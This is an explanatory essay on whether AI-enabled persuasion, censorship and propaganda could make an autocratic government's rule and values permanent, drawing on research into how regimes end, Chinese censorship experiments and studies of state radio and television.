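# Could governments use AI to shape citizens' beliefs and make their rule permanent?

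## What is value lock-in, and how could changing people's beliefs produce it?

Governments have long tried to influence what their citizens believe, through schools, newspapers, broadcasting and censorship. Some writers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will let a government do this so thoroughly that its rule and the values behind it become permanent.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes this fear in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines models far more powerful than today's, present in people's daily lives and able to study and influence them over months or years. Such models, he writes, would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He writes that a ruler could use them to secure loyalty even under repression that most populations would otherwise resist.

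As evidence, Amodei cites "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop or deepen during long exchanges with a chatbot, and "AI girlfriends", chatbots that their users treat as romantic partners. Both suggest that current models can strongly affect some people, but they are much weaker evidence that a third party could choose the direction of the effect. People with AI girlfriends usually went looking for one, and nobody chose the content of the delusions. A government would have to lead millions of people, many of them uninterested or hostile, to one particular set of opinions. Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. He also lists propaganda beside autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI advice on strategy, so his wider worry about AI and autocracy does not depend only on persuasion.

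### Lock-in and path-dependence

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.) They consider a feature of the future locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterward. Value lock-in is an event after which the values of powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a much narrower range than was possible before.

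Finnveden and his co-authors reserve the term "lock-in" for changes that last until civilisation ends, or at least for millions of years, so a dynasty of three centuries would not count.

They considered the philosopher Toby Ord's older definition, under which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. They rejected it because "impossible" raises the question "for whom?", which is hard to answer when someone has created the beings concerned to dislike certain changes. This difficulty matters here because citizens who have learned from childhood to love their government may be able to overthrow it but never want to.

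In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, makes a similar complaint about the word "lock-in". He calls Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition the best he knows, but finds the name awkward because it suggests a condition that nobody can escape. In some of the most important cases, the people in power could change course but never do. Calling a society locked in whenever its present state persists does not help either. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of very advanced AI, the winner's system of government might change many times, but it could still matter forever which country had won.

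MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the distant future to be. The boundary between this and lock-in is vague, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear before an outcome counts as locked in. The two works differ more in their claims. Finnveden and his co-authors argue mainly that AGI would make very stable institutions feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build them. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have persistent path-dependent effects.

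The definition of value lock-in concerns the values of powerful actors, not those of ordinary citizens. Preference shaping, or deliberately changing what people believe or want, could therefore cause lock-in only indirectly. Citizens who want the regime will not rise against it, and soldiers and officials who want it will carry out its orders. Future leaders will start out with the regime's values because they grow up among those citizens.

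### A lasting regime and lasting values

People can easily confuse a government's survival with the survival of what it stands for. In *New Data Set*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) distinguish how long a leader stays in office, how long a regime lasts and how long a country stays autocratic without a break. They define a regime as the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. In Iran, two shahs, father and son, ruled under one regime from 1925. A revolution in 1979 put clerics in power, with a new elite and very different policies at home and abroad. Iran had no democratic period between the two regimes, so a dataset that tracked only whether the country was an autocracy would show no change.

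Values can also change while a regime stays in power. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and his co-authors cite, argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and in China, where the Communist Party still rules. Values can also outlast regimes, as those in the Bible have outlived every government its writers lived under.

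MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more for the long-term future than the persistence of a particular ruler or regime. He contrasts a dictatorship like the one in the novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly hates the system and obeys because it must, with one whose citizens sincerely endorse the system because someone with sufficiently advanced technology designed them to. He expects a dictatorship after AGI to look more like the second, which would not need to watch its people at all.

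### What people think, what they say and what they believe others think

Those two populations look the same in public. Dorota, an invented citizen, runs a pharmacy in a one-party state. She thinks the president is a crook and would vote him out if she could do it safely. That is her *private preference*, what she would say about the regime if saying it had no consequences. But she hangs his portrait behind her counter, and when a pollster calls, she says she approves of him. That is her *public preference*, what she says or shows to others. A gap between the two that is caused by social or political pressure is called preference falsification.

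Dorota also supposes that most of the town admires the president, because every shop in the street has his portrait. This belief about her neighbours' views is her *perceived opinion*, and it may be wrong. The baker may despise him too, and may have drawn the same conclusion from the portrait in the pharmacy.

A government has different means of working on each of these:

- **Fear** acts on her public preference. If the police arrest people for jokes about the president, Dorota keeps the portrait up. Her opinion of him stays where it was, or sinks.
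- **Propaganda** is an attempt on her private preference. State television credits the president with the new hospital, and perhaps she begins to like him.
- **Censorship** works on her private preference by omission, when officials delete a report about his brother's building contracts before she can read it. When they delete her neighbours' complaints, they alter her perceived opinion as well.
- **Astroturfing** means posting or acting under false identities so that organised messages look like the views of ordinary people. Its main target is perceived opinion. Five hundred invented townspeople who praise the president online may leave Dorota's own view untouched and convince her that she is alone in it.

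Any of these can produce a quiet town, but only a change in private preference would match what Amodei describes. A town that is quiet from fear, or from a mistaken idea of what the majority thinks, can quickly move to open opposition. If the baker takes down his portrait and nothing happens to him, Dorota may take down hers, and then the butcher may follow. This is called a cascade, because each person's open opposition makes it safe enough for the next person to join.

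Communist Hungary is a small real example of how misleading a lack of open opposition can be. Ödön Szabó, who fled the country as a boy after the failed uprising of 1956, recalled in Swissinfo's *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?* that opponents of the regime kept silent. About 40 years ago, he told a Hungarian association in Switzerland that communism was nearing its end. A friend of his father's replied that he was young and that it would never happen, but it did a few years later.

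### How autocracies have ended

A permanent autocracy would have to avoid everything that has ended autocracies so far. Most people picture a crowd in a square, which is what happened in Romania. In December 1989, after riots in the town of Timișoara, the government called a rally in Bucharest for the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu to condemn the rioters. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Soldiers soon arrested him, and a firing squad executed him and his wife after a summary trial.

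Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, recounts this episode to show how atypical it is. He counted the autocratic leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. In the 303 cases where the cause was clear, members of the regime removed 205 leaders, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

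Revolts have since become more common relative to coups as a way for autocrats to lose power. Military coups accounted for almost half of all autocrats' departures in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10% in the decade up to 2012, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. The share leaving amid revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz partly attribute this rise to social media, which lets people make their discontent public and so makes others more likely to join in. They add that rulers can use the same tools to track opponents.

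Rulers who survive for decades face a different mix of dangers. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *After Putin* (2022) looked at leaders with 20 years or more in power after the Cold War, excluding monarchs. Death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. Revolts ousted 24% and coups 10%. The categories overlap more than the figures suggest, because visible splits among the elite often encourage people to protest, and security chiefs then decide whether to protect the leader, as they did in Bucharest.

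Naming an heir is risky for a ruler, since the heir can gather supporters and push him out early. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe after he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. But Kendall-Taylor found in *When Dictators Die* that a leader's death in office, unlike most other changes of leader, rarely opens the way to a new regime. Frantz explained to Swissinfo that many members of the elite have taken part in repression or corruption, so they rally behind a successor for fear of prosecution under anyone else. More generally, Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that did collapse gave way to another autocracy.

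*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. Coups were the most common way for a regime to end, closely followed by changes guided by the people in power, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Counts of fallen leaders tend to miss these guided changes. Endings through defeat in war peaked in the Napoleonic period and around the end of the Second World War.

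Changing citizens' beliefs would protect a ruler most directly from revolt and public pressure, which together made up about a fifth of the irregular exits in Svolik's count. It would prevent a coup only if generals and ministers came to share the beliefs, and it would do little to stop a foreign army. Force could also suppress some revolts and public pressure, but Amodei points out that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that many will refuse to go beyond a certain point. A ruler whose soldiers and police were machines could survive the hatred of the whole population, and would have less reason to change people's beliefs. Weak evidence for mass persuasion would therefore count against only one route to permanent rule.

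### What the claim needs

For shaped beliefs to make a government's rule and values permanent, five things have to be true:

1. Beliefs can be moved far. A few extra percentage points of approval (65% instead of 60%, say) will not do. People must come to accept treatment that they would otherwise resist.
2. They stay moved, or the government can renew the effect for as long as it needs to.
3. The next generation acquires them. Otherwise the work starts again with every child.
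4. The rulers keep both their values and their grip. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev, a reformer from inside the party, became its leader.
5. No outside power interrupts, whether by invasion or by example. Caplan argues that the sight of richer and happier societies abroad cost Soviet party members their faith in their own system.

The questions that follow take these conditions in turn.

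All five have to hold at once, so the whole claim is less likely than any one part of it. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all five would hold about three times in a hundred. They are probably not independent, though, because an AI system that could change adults' political beliefs could perhaps also reinforce the change every day and teach the children. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a rough estimate of below 1% for a related outcome, in which a totalitarian regime dominates much of the world and entrenches itself indefinitely by whatever means. The organisation says it is very uncertain about the figure.

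## Does censorship change what people believe?

A government can make its rule permanent by shaping beliefs only if it can change them a great deal. Censorship is the natural method to examine first, because almost every autocracy uses it and its effects have been tested in an experiment. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang lifted censorship for hundreds of randomly chosen students in China and tracked their opinions.

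China's government controls online information in two main ways. Domestic websites and social media companies remove posts and articles, often on orders from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The government cannot give orders to foreign sites, so it blocks many of them, including Google, YouTube, the BBC and the *New York Times*, with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall. In the mid-2010s people could get past the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN) or a similar tool. Some tools were free, and the best cost about $25 a month. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018 draft) estimates that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

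The few people who pay to evade censorship differ from everyone else to begin with, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about censorship's effects. At the universities Chen and Yang studied, those who paid came from richer and politically better connected families. Giving out the tools at random avoids this problem.

### A free way past the firewall

The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and covered roughly 1,400 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. About two-thirds received a free 18-month subscription to a circumvention tool, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* from SCCEI, Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy. The rest stayed behind the firewall. During the first four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students in both groups to read foreign news.

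The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced students to blocked news sites and pointed out that Chinese outlets often reported the same events differently. Over the next two months, students received four short quizzes and earned $2.50 for each correct answer. They could find the answers in a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

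Some students got the same newsletters and quizzes but not the tool, so they could not open the sites. The researchers included this group to check whether their hints, rather than the news itself, were changing people's answers. These students' views hardly differed from those of students who received nothing.

Chen and Yang could see every foreign site that students visited through the tool, and the students knew that the service kept logs. The researchers also surveyed everyone at the start, after about six months and at the end.

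Access alone had almost no effect. Only about 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. The students who used the tool spent about half their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of these active users regularly read foreign news, and that share did not grow over time.

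The newsletters made little difference to reading either. Once the paid quizzes began, students with the tool went from reading almost no *New York Times* to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week. By comparison, the newspaper's American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its website.

Students who had received the encouragement were still reading a year after the last paid quiz, and they read more in weeks when the paper carried more stories that Chinese outlets would not cover. Around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, the period of political violence that Mao Zedong launched in 1966, they spent about nine minutes on the site, compared with about two for students with access alone, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew them.

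### How far opinions moved

At the end of the experiment, the students who had received both the tool and the encouragement knew more about what the government had hidden. They were 42.4% more likely than others to have heard of protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014, and 13.7% more likely to know of foreign ones such as the Arab Spring. When Chen and Yang asked about a protest they had made up, the "Tomorrow Revolution", almost nobody said they had heard of it, so the students were not simply claiming to know more.

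Uncensored news lowered their opinion of the government. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated its economic performance 1.25 points lower than other students did and its political performance 1.31 points lower. Their trust in the central government was about a fifth lower. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, with the share rising from roughly 21% to 35%. But they were no more likely to report having voted in a local election or joined a protest, and protests threaten a government in a way that emigration does not.

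The news did not always make the students more accurate, either. Chen and Yang paid them for good forecasts of the economy. The encouraged group expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, but it ended at 3,307. They also overestimated American growth by more than the other students did. Their views had moved towards the outlook of the newspaper they were reading, though Chen and Yang say they cannot separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of being persuaded.

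When all students are ranked on all the measures together, the typical student with the tool and the encouragement rose from the 47th percentile to the 56th, according to Lantern's database of research on censorship, which summarises the published paper. In the 2018 draft, Chen and Yang also estimated what share of students who did not already hold a given critical view came to hold it because they actively used the tool. The median across their measures was about 45%, compared with 3 to 8% in a well-known estimate of the effect of Fox News on American voters. The percentile shift looks smaller partly because it includes students who never used the tool.

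These changes seem to have been in students' private views, not just in what they were willing to say. Before the experiment began, Chen and Yang checked whether students were being cautious in their answers. They used a version of the list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody reveals a view on the sensitive one. The sensitive statement was "I completely trust the central government of China". By this method, 69.7% of students rejected it, compared with 68.9% of those asked directly. However, denying *complete* trust is a fairly mild admission, and students might have been more guarded about whether the party should rule at all.

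Students kept their access to uncensored news until just before the final survey, so the results show only that opinions stay changed while people can still read it. It is unknown whether the students' opinions would drift back if the firewall cut them off from that news for several years.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Fear or Friction*, a 2014 lecture at the UC Irvine School of Law, the political scientist Margaret Roberts compared two ways censorship can work. Fear works when people know a subject is dangerous and avoid it. Friction makes information slightly harder or more expensive to get, and can work on people who never notice it, since a blocked page may look like a bad connection. In later work Roberts added flooding, putting out so much other material that people are less likely to come across what the government wants to hide. Astroturfing is one way to do this. Friction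 and flooding, unlike fear, can affect private preferences, because people may never see the news that would have changed their minds.

Chen and Yang's results fit friction better than fear. A payment of $2.50 is unlikely to overcome a serious fear of the police, yet it was enough to get students reading. Students also knew that the service logged their browsing, and most still used it to view pornography at least once. But fear may have mattered more to the people around them. At the lower-ranked of the two universities, severe political pressure forced Chen and Yang to stop recruiting early.

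Fewer than 1% of the students said they were unaware of censorship, but they seem to have underestimated how much they were missing. Before the experiment, most doubted that a foreign newspaper would tell them much that a Chinese one had not. After several months of reading one, they valued foreign news more, trusted it more, and were willing to pay 34% more for access. Chen and Yang do not rule out that habit explains part of the lasting change, but habit alone would not necessarily have changed the students' opinion of the newspapers.

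Yang told the American Economic Association that growing up with a blocked internet may keep demand for foreign news low. This could affect whether the next generation adopts a regime's preferred beliefs. Children who have never had an open internet may be satisfied with the domestic version, even if their parents remember the open one and miss it. Still, the students in Beijing had grown up with a blocked internet, and a few dollars and some quizzes were enough to change their habits.

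Low demand also explains why the government can tolerate holes in the firewall, since few people use them to read foreign news. The government shuts down some of the cheaper tools for getting around the firewall during politically delicate periods such as the annual People's Congress, so it could block more the rest of the year. Chen and Yang presume that it holds back because many businesses need a connection to the rest of the world.

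### Could a few readers inform everyone else?

A government could not rely on low demand for foreign news to keep people uninformed if the few who read it told everyone else. Chen and Yang tested this in the dormitories, where students live four to a room. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. That is close to the rate at which non-political information spread among Harvard undergraduates in an earlier experiment.

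Several things slow the spread of censored news. A student who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it. Students who have heard of it tend to assume that everyone else has too, so they see no reason to bring it up. Social media companies delete messages about it. People who already evade censorship also tend to live together. About three-quarters of the students who had a tool for evading it before the experiment had a roommate with one, compared with about a quarter of the other students.

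Chen and Yang used these results to simulate what would happen if every student received the tool. For each simulated student, they estimated the chance of learning about an event directly from foreign news. They then worked out how many of the student's roommates were likely to know about it, and added the chance that one of them would pass it on. Their example was the Panama Papers, a huge leak in 2016 of records about offshore companies. In the 2018 draft, the results were:

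| Scenario | Students who could answer a question about the leak |
|---|---|
| Before any change | about 65% |
| Free access for everyone | about 68% |
| Free access and four months of encouragement | 98% |
| After the free subscriptions end | above 90% |

The same firewall is robust in the second row and fragile in the third, and the only difference is whether people want the content it blocks. About half of the increase came from students' own reading and half from their roommates.

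The last row is based on the generous assumption that 72% of the newly exposed students would pay to keep their access. In the experiment, about 23% renewed, or 52% counting students who said they would buy some other tool. The simulation also leaves out any reaction by the government, which would be unlikely to ignore all students reading the *New York Times*. Chen and Yang acknowledge this omission, and add that mass access might also have larger effects than a small experiment can capture, because reading foreign news would come to seem normal and safe.

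### What the censors delete

Deleting posts on Chinese social media has a different purpose from blocking foreign newspapers. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) investigated that purpose in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They downloaded millions of posts before censors could reach them and later checked which ones had disappeared.

The censors concentrated on posts about events that might lead to collective action, such as protests, rather than on criticism of the government. According to Lantern's summary, they deleted about 80% of posts about these events, whether the writer supported the government or attacked it, and about 10% of posts on other subjects.

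A correlation like this could have other causes, so King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on many Chinese sites, submitted different kinds of texts at random and recorded which ones the censors removed. They also set up their own social media site and had Chinese firms install the usual censorship software on it. They found the same pattern, with censors generally allowing criticism but often blocking posts about events with potential for collective action.

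When censors leave up a complaint about a corrupt mayor but delete news of a march against him, they make it harder for people to find out that others are ready to act. This can stop a cascade of protests from starting, even though it does little to improve anyone's opinion of the mayor.

The tolerance for criticism has limits. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, found that they tended to allow complaints about the government's performance but block challenges to the party's right to lead. They were much more likely to block a text that combined the two. Readers of such a press can learn that hospitals are bad, but will seldom see anyone conclude that a different party should run them. Blocking that conclusion may shape private preferences more than deleting protest news does, although a survey of media professionals cannot measure the effect on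 readers.

Censorship takes a lot of labour. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, a worker at a major Chinese search engine said in 2024 that first-line reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day, and more than 3,000 companies exist only to supply such workers. Automatic filters already help them. Better AI could make deletion cheaper and faster, and chatbots that avoid the same subjects could extend censorship to questions people ask in private. That would tighten control over protest, but it would have made less difference to the students in Beijing, who ignored foreign news even when they could access it for free.

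### When censorship backfires

Friction works best when people barely notice it, so a government that suddenly blocks something popular takes a risk. On 29 September 2014, the third day of a sit-in in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, where photographs of the protest had been circulating. Roberts and her co-author William Hobbs told the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against censorship, that the Chinese government may have wanted to keep unrest from spreading to the mainland.

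The block reduced Instagram use overall. But Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that it also led many users to evade the firewall for the first time, mainly because they wanted their photographs back. According to Lantern's summary, an estimated 53% of active users, or 8 to 16 million people, kept using Instagram through circumvention tools. These tools also let them open everything else the firewall blocked. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block.

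Most of the newcomers to Twitter were not dissidents when they joined, and about 80% of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment or sport. Within two days, however, they were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established Chinese users were, according to another summary in Lantern's database. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It resembles what happened in Beijing, except that nobody had to pay these users to look at uncensored news. They had found a way past censorship for another reason, and then came across politics at a time when there was news.

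A crisis can have a similar effect without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, studied the early months of the pandemic, when people in China badly wanted reliable news. More of them got past the firewall, and they also read about long-censored subjects unrelated to the virus. Demand for uncensored information therefore stays low in quiet years but can rise within days when people are frightened, which is when a government most needs it to stay low.

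Neither episode brought down the government, and Instagram use fell despite the evasion. But both show that a censor who wants to shape beliefs over decades has to avoid sudden, conspicuous moves, even during emergencies, when they are most tempting.

### Getting used to censorship

Over time, a government might teach people to accept censorship. The political scientist Tony Zirui Yang argues that this has happened in China, where censors remove a great deal of non-political material. He proposes that people who see trivial posts disappear come to regard censorship as an ordinary part of running the internet. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* describes his evidence, a very large collection of censored posts and two survey experiments in China. Learning that the authorities also censor non-political content made people more supportive of censorship.

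Citizens can also take part in censorship. In another of his surveys, more than half of respondents said they had reported online content for removal, according to PoliSciData's *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China*. Those who had were more supportive of state censorship. An experiment indicated that reporting itself raises support, so the difference may not be only because people who like censorship report more.

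This acceptance seems to depend partly on not knowing the details. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a survey experiment accompanied by 50 interviews in China, people who read revealing information about the state's digital control became markedly less supportive of it. The effect was weaker for censorship than for surveillance, which fits the idea that people have grown more used to censorship. But at a conference in June 2026, the researcher Wenqing Cheng suggested that this normalisation might not fully explain the apathy or support that many Chinese citizens show (reported in Bruns (2026), *User Experiences of Censorship in China*).

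Approval of censorship is itself a preference, and it helps a government that wants lasting influence, because people who approve of the firewall are unlikely to look for a way around it. But people can accept that officials delete vulgar jokes without being devoted to those officials.

### What students can and cannot tell us

Undergraduates at an elite university in Beijing do not represent China's 1.4 billion people well, and it is not clear whether studying them overstates or understates the effect of foreign news. They are curious and good with technology, so they may respond to it more than most people would. But they already knew a lot. More than half of the students with neither the tool nor a roommate who had it could answer the question about the Panama Papers. Many also come from families that do well under the present system.

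Reading foreign news changed opinions most among students who had started out less informed or more favourable to the government, and among those from poorer families. This suggests that an ordinary citizen who read foreign news every week might change their opinions more than the typical student did, but they would probably be less likely to start reading it. At the elite university, 22% of participants had a circumvention tool before the experiment, compared with 3.4% at the lower-ranked one.

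Outside information does not always turn people against their rulers. Chen and Yang cite work by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that East Germans who could watch West German television became more supportive of the communist regime. They also cite an experiment by Haifeng Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh in which reading selected foreign articles about other countries improved Chinese participants' opinion of China, at least briefly. Coverage in the *New York Times* during the eventful years of 2016 and 2017 may have been unusually damaging to the Chinese government's reputation.

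The evidence suggests that censorship makes private preferences more favourable to a government, mostly by keeping people from learning things that would lower their opinion of it. The effect is fairly large for those who start reading uncensored news. But censorship falls well short of producing the devotion that Amodei fears. After a lifetime of censored news, nearly 70% of the students in Beijing did not say they completely trusted the central government.

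## How far do state broadcasts and schooling persuade, and how long does it last?

Censorship only removes information, so a government that wants people to admire it must also spread its own messages, mainly through broadcasting and schools.

*Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026) reviews two decades of research and describes four ways propaganda can work. It can persuade citizens. It can display the regime's strength, which may deter opponents who believe none of it. It can change what people think their neighbours believe, and it can let junior officials show loyalty to their superiors. Only persuasion changes private preferences directly, so the amount of propaganda in a country is poor evidence that anyone believes it.

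Studies of persuasion face the same problem as studies of censorship, because people choose what they watch, and a government's supporters are likely to choose its channel. Researchers have got round this by comparing towns that a signal reached with similar towns where terrain, such as a ridge, blocked it. The terrain usually has nothing to do with a town's politics, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

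### What broadcasts changed

The political slant of German radio reversed in 1933, which makes it an unusually good test of whether broadcasts persuade. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues, 2015) studied the effects. In the last years of German democracy, the government broadcast political news that favoured it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and his government took over the broadcasts, and in the five weeks before the last competitive election, radio began to help the Nazis. Later it helped them recruit party members and led more ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities.

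By the time of that election the Nazis could also intimidate voters, but they did so both in towns with good radio reception and in towns without it, so intimidation does not easily explain the difference between them. The quick reversal suggests that a government can win votes within weeks of taking over the radio, but the previous government's messages lost their effect just as quickly.

A Russian study tested the opposite case, in which some voters could hear a rival to the government's version of events. In 1999 NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without the signal in that December's parliamentary election. It found that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points,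 raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Among people who had told interviewers a month earlier that they planned to vote the same way, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than those who did not.

An effect of nearly nine points is very large for a party that won about 23% of the vote. But the government party was only a few months old, so hardly anyone was firmly loyal to it. Opinions about a new party are probably much easier to move than opinions about a regime that people have lived under all their lives. The result also shows how much a government can gain by removing a single competing channel. In 2001 a state-controlled company took over NTV.

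The most violent case is Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide against the Tutsi minority in 1994. At least 500,000 Tutsis died. The radio station RTLM, which members of the extremist movement had founded the year before, called for the Tutsis' extermination. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the killing the station caused.

He used radio engineering software and a detailed relief map to calculate how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM from its two transmitters. He compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill happened to block the signal. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for the violence.

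A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM's radio coverage, roughly a typical difference between villages, raised participation in the genocide by 12 to 13%. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to the station, around a tenth of the total. A second station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect, so the cause seems to have been RTLM's broadcasts rather than radio reception in general.

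Besides stirring up hatred, the broadcasts made it clear that the new government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property. They also threatened Hutus who refused to join in by treating them as accomplices of the enemy, and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man who joined the killing after listening might have come to hate his neighbours, or he might equally have concluded that killing them was now profitable and refusing was dangerous. Yanagizawa-Drott's figures cannot separate these motives, and only hatred would be the kind of change in preferences that Amodei's scenario requires.

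Much of the effect also spread by word of mouth. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages that could hear it, and another 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages. Other researchers' interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person. Propaganda can therefore do enormous harm without persuading most of its listeners.

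### Who is easiest to persuade

Adena and her colleagues found that antisemitic Nazi radio broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced support for Nazi policies in places where antisemitism had historically been weak.

A government that wants to make its rule permanent has to win over the people who disagree with it, since its supporters need little persuading. On this evidence, a message that gains support among sympathisers can push opponents further away. A national average can hide this, because the gains among sympathisers offset the losses among opponents.

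Education matters too, though in a less obvious way. Huang and Chen discuss an idea from the political scientists Barbara Geddes and John Zaller, who argued that a message has to pass two hurdles. It must reach a person, and the person must accept it. Educated people follow the news more closely, so more official messages reach them, but they are also better at resisting what they hear. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

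- messages reach 20% of people with little schooling, and 90% of those reached accept them
- messages reach 60% of people with a middling education, and 60% of those reached accept them
- messages reach 90% of highly educated people, and 20% of those reached accept them.

Multiplying the two steps gives 18%, 36% and 18%, so the people in the middle are the most persuadable. Huang and Chen cite a study of China by John Kennedy that fits this pattern. Educated citizens there showed more support for the political system, but the most educated were more resistant to its messages.

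In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott found suggestive evidence that the radio station RTLM had its greatest effect in villages where fewer people had been to school or could read. This is compatible with Geddes and Zaller's argument. People can follow the radio without being able to read, and if a message reaches everyone about equally, people differ only in how much they resist it.

A state broadcaster cannot overcome resistance simply by praising the government more. In a model by Scott Gehlbach and Konstantin Sonin, which Huang and Chen describe, citizens decide whether the news is worth watching, and too much bias drives away the audience the government wanted to influence. This may be why some state news is subtler than people expect. Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal, whose work Huang and Chen also review, examined daily economic reports on Russia's largest state television network. The network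 reported bad economic news and persuaded viewers by choosing whom to credit and whom to blame. A viewer who knows that prices have risen would not believe a report that they had fallen, but might believe that foreigners were responsible.

### When foreign television made people more content

Many viewers will turn away from state broadcasts if they have an alternative. In the 1980s about 85 to 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which was much more popular than their own. Every evening it showed them a richer and freer country in their own language, and it covered East German politics extensively. Many scholars assumed it must have eroded support for the communist regime.

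In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this with surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret. Researchers at a state institute had questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, between November 1988 and February 1989. Some lived in the Dresden district, where most people could not receive West German television because the transmitters were too far away and hills blocked the signal. About 64% of respondents there never watched it, compared with 2% in the other seven districts.

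A simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers shows almost no difference in their support for the regime. But people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, which would hide any increase in support that watching caused. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts. In its simplest form, their method takes the difference in support between Dresden and the other districts and divides it by the difference in the share of people who watched. This gives the effect on people who watched only because they lived where they could, about 62% of the sample. The method works only if Dresden resembled the other districts in everything else that affected political views. Kern and Hainmueller checked its housing, consumer spending, pollution and votes in 1946, before television arrived, and found nothing unusual.

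Western television made young East Germans more supportive of the regime. It raised their agreement with three statements, including "I feel closely attached to East Germany", by about 0.19 to 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4, which Kern and Hainmueller describe as an increase of 11 to 15%.

Entertainment explains the result better than news does. East Germans who watched West German television were considerably more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, by about 0.4 on a five-point scale. In a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, an evening of western films and game shows made life easier to bear. The other explanation is that news about crime and unemployment might have put viewers off the West. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could have been chance.

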